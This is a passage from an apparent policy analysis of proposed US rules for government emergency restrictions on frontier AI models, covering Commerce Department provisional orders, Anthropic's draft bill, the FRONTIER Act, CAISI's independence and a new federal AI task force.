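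The 90-day limit suits a restriction aimed at foreign adversaries. Open models take about four to seven months to catch up with frontier models in hacking, so an open model that matches the restricted one would probably appear during the second or third 90-day period. Each renewal should therefore include a new comparison with Chinese models.

These rules would have given Anthropic only part of the protection it lacked in June. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger and say what would lift the restriction. He could hardly have claimed that there was no time for a warning, since officials said they had already spent hours pleading with the company. He might also have struggled to show that a jailbreak threatened 50 lives or $1 billion when, by Anthropic's account, it revealed minor flaws. But the controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. The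 act doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, and courts could review them before a final order only on constitutional grounds. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" before anyone could block it. The court could then halt the model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Requiring a court's approval first is the strongest protection against a political grudge, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after June.

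Safety advocates sharply criticised the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) also called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and update the part that overrides some state AI laws.

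Going to court doesn't have to be slow, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Proving that a disaster is imminent is harder. When a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, nobody may be planning an attack with it yet, but by the time somebody is, it will be too late to withdraw the weights. A better threshold for such cases would be based on how likely serious harm is over the model's lifetime, rather than how soon it will occur.

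The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the Commerce Department from sending an export control letter just to avoid a hearing. But the rule applies only when that risk is the government's reason for acting, so officials could still send such a letter to preserve the American lead in AI. If a letter gave no reason, like Lutnick's, the company would have to prove what the reason was. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same procedure for any order that shuts down a hosted model.

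Even that wouldn't help much with informal pressure. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and a company afraid to refuse such a request is probably also afraid to sue. A duty to report every such request to Congress within a few days would at least put the requests on record.

Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but the FRONTIER Act is weak here too, because its emergency section doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods for judging the danger. If the Secretary has published methods, a final order has to include a technical assessment that applies them, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could choose not to publish any. Requiring CAISI to publish the methods and carry out the assessment would solve this.

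CAISI would also need some protection from the Secretary, who under H.R. 9363 would appoint its director for no fixed term. Every proposal except Warner's puts most of the power in the Commerce Department, which already licenses chip exports. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, accused Lutnick and the department of "corrupt abuse of power" in connection with the chipmaker Nvidia. The allegation comes from a political opponent and concerns chips. Still, a director with a fixed term could more easily contradict a Secretary who wanted a particular result, especially if the Secretary had to explain any dismissal to Congress.

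### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

In early October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Lau and colleagues list its vice chairs as Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

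The task force has no reported power to test, license or block a model, so for now CAISI still needs developers' permission to test and BIS still controls exports. The task force's influence will depend largely on its recommendations. An intelligence chief leads it and none of its named leaders is from the Commerce Department, so it may well favour a larger role for the intelligence agencies.

The FTC, which Ferguson leads, can already compel developers to provide some of the information that CAISI has to ask for. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their safeguards and recent AI security incidents, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. But if developers think that whatever they tell CAISI will reach the FTC through the task force, they may tell CAISI less.

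Clayton's assessment is due about a month after Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. The party hasn't decided what kind of AI law it wants or who should write it. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).
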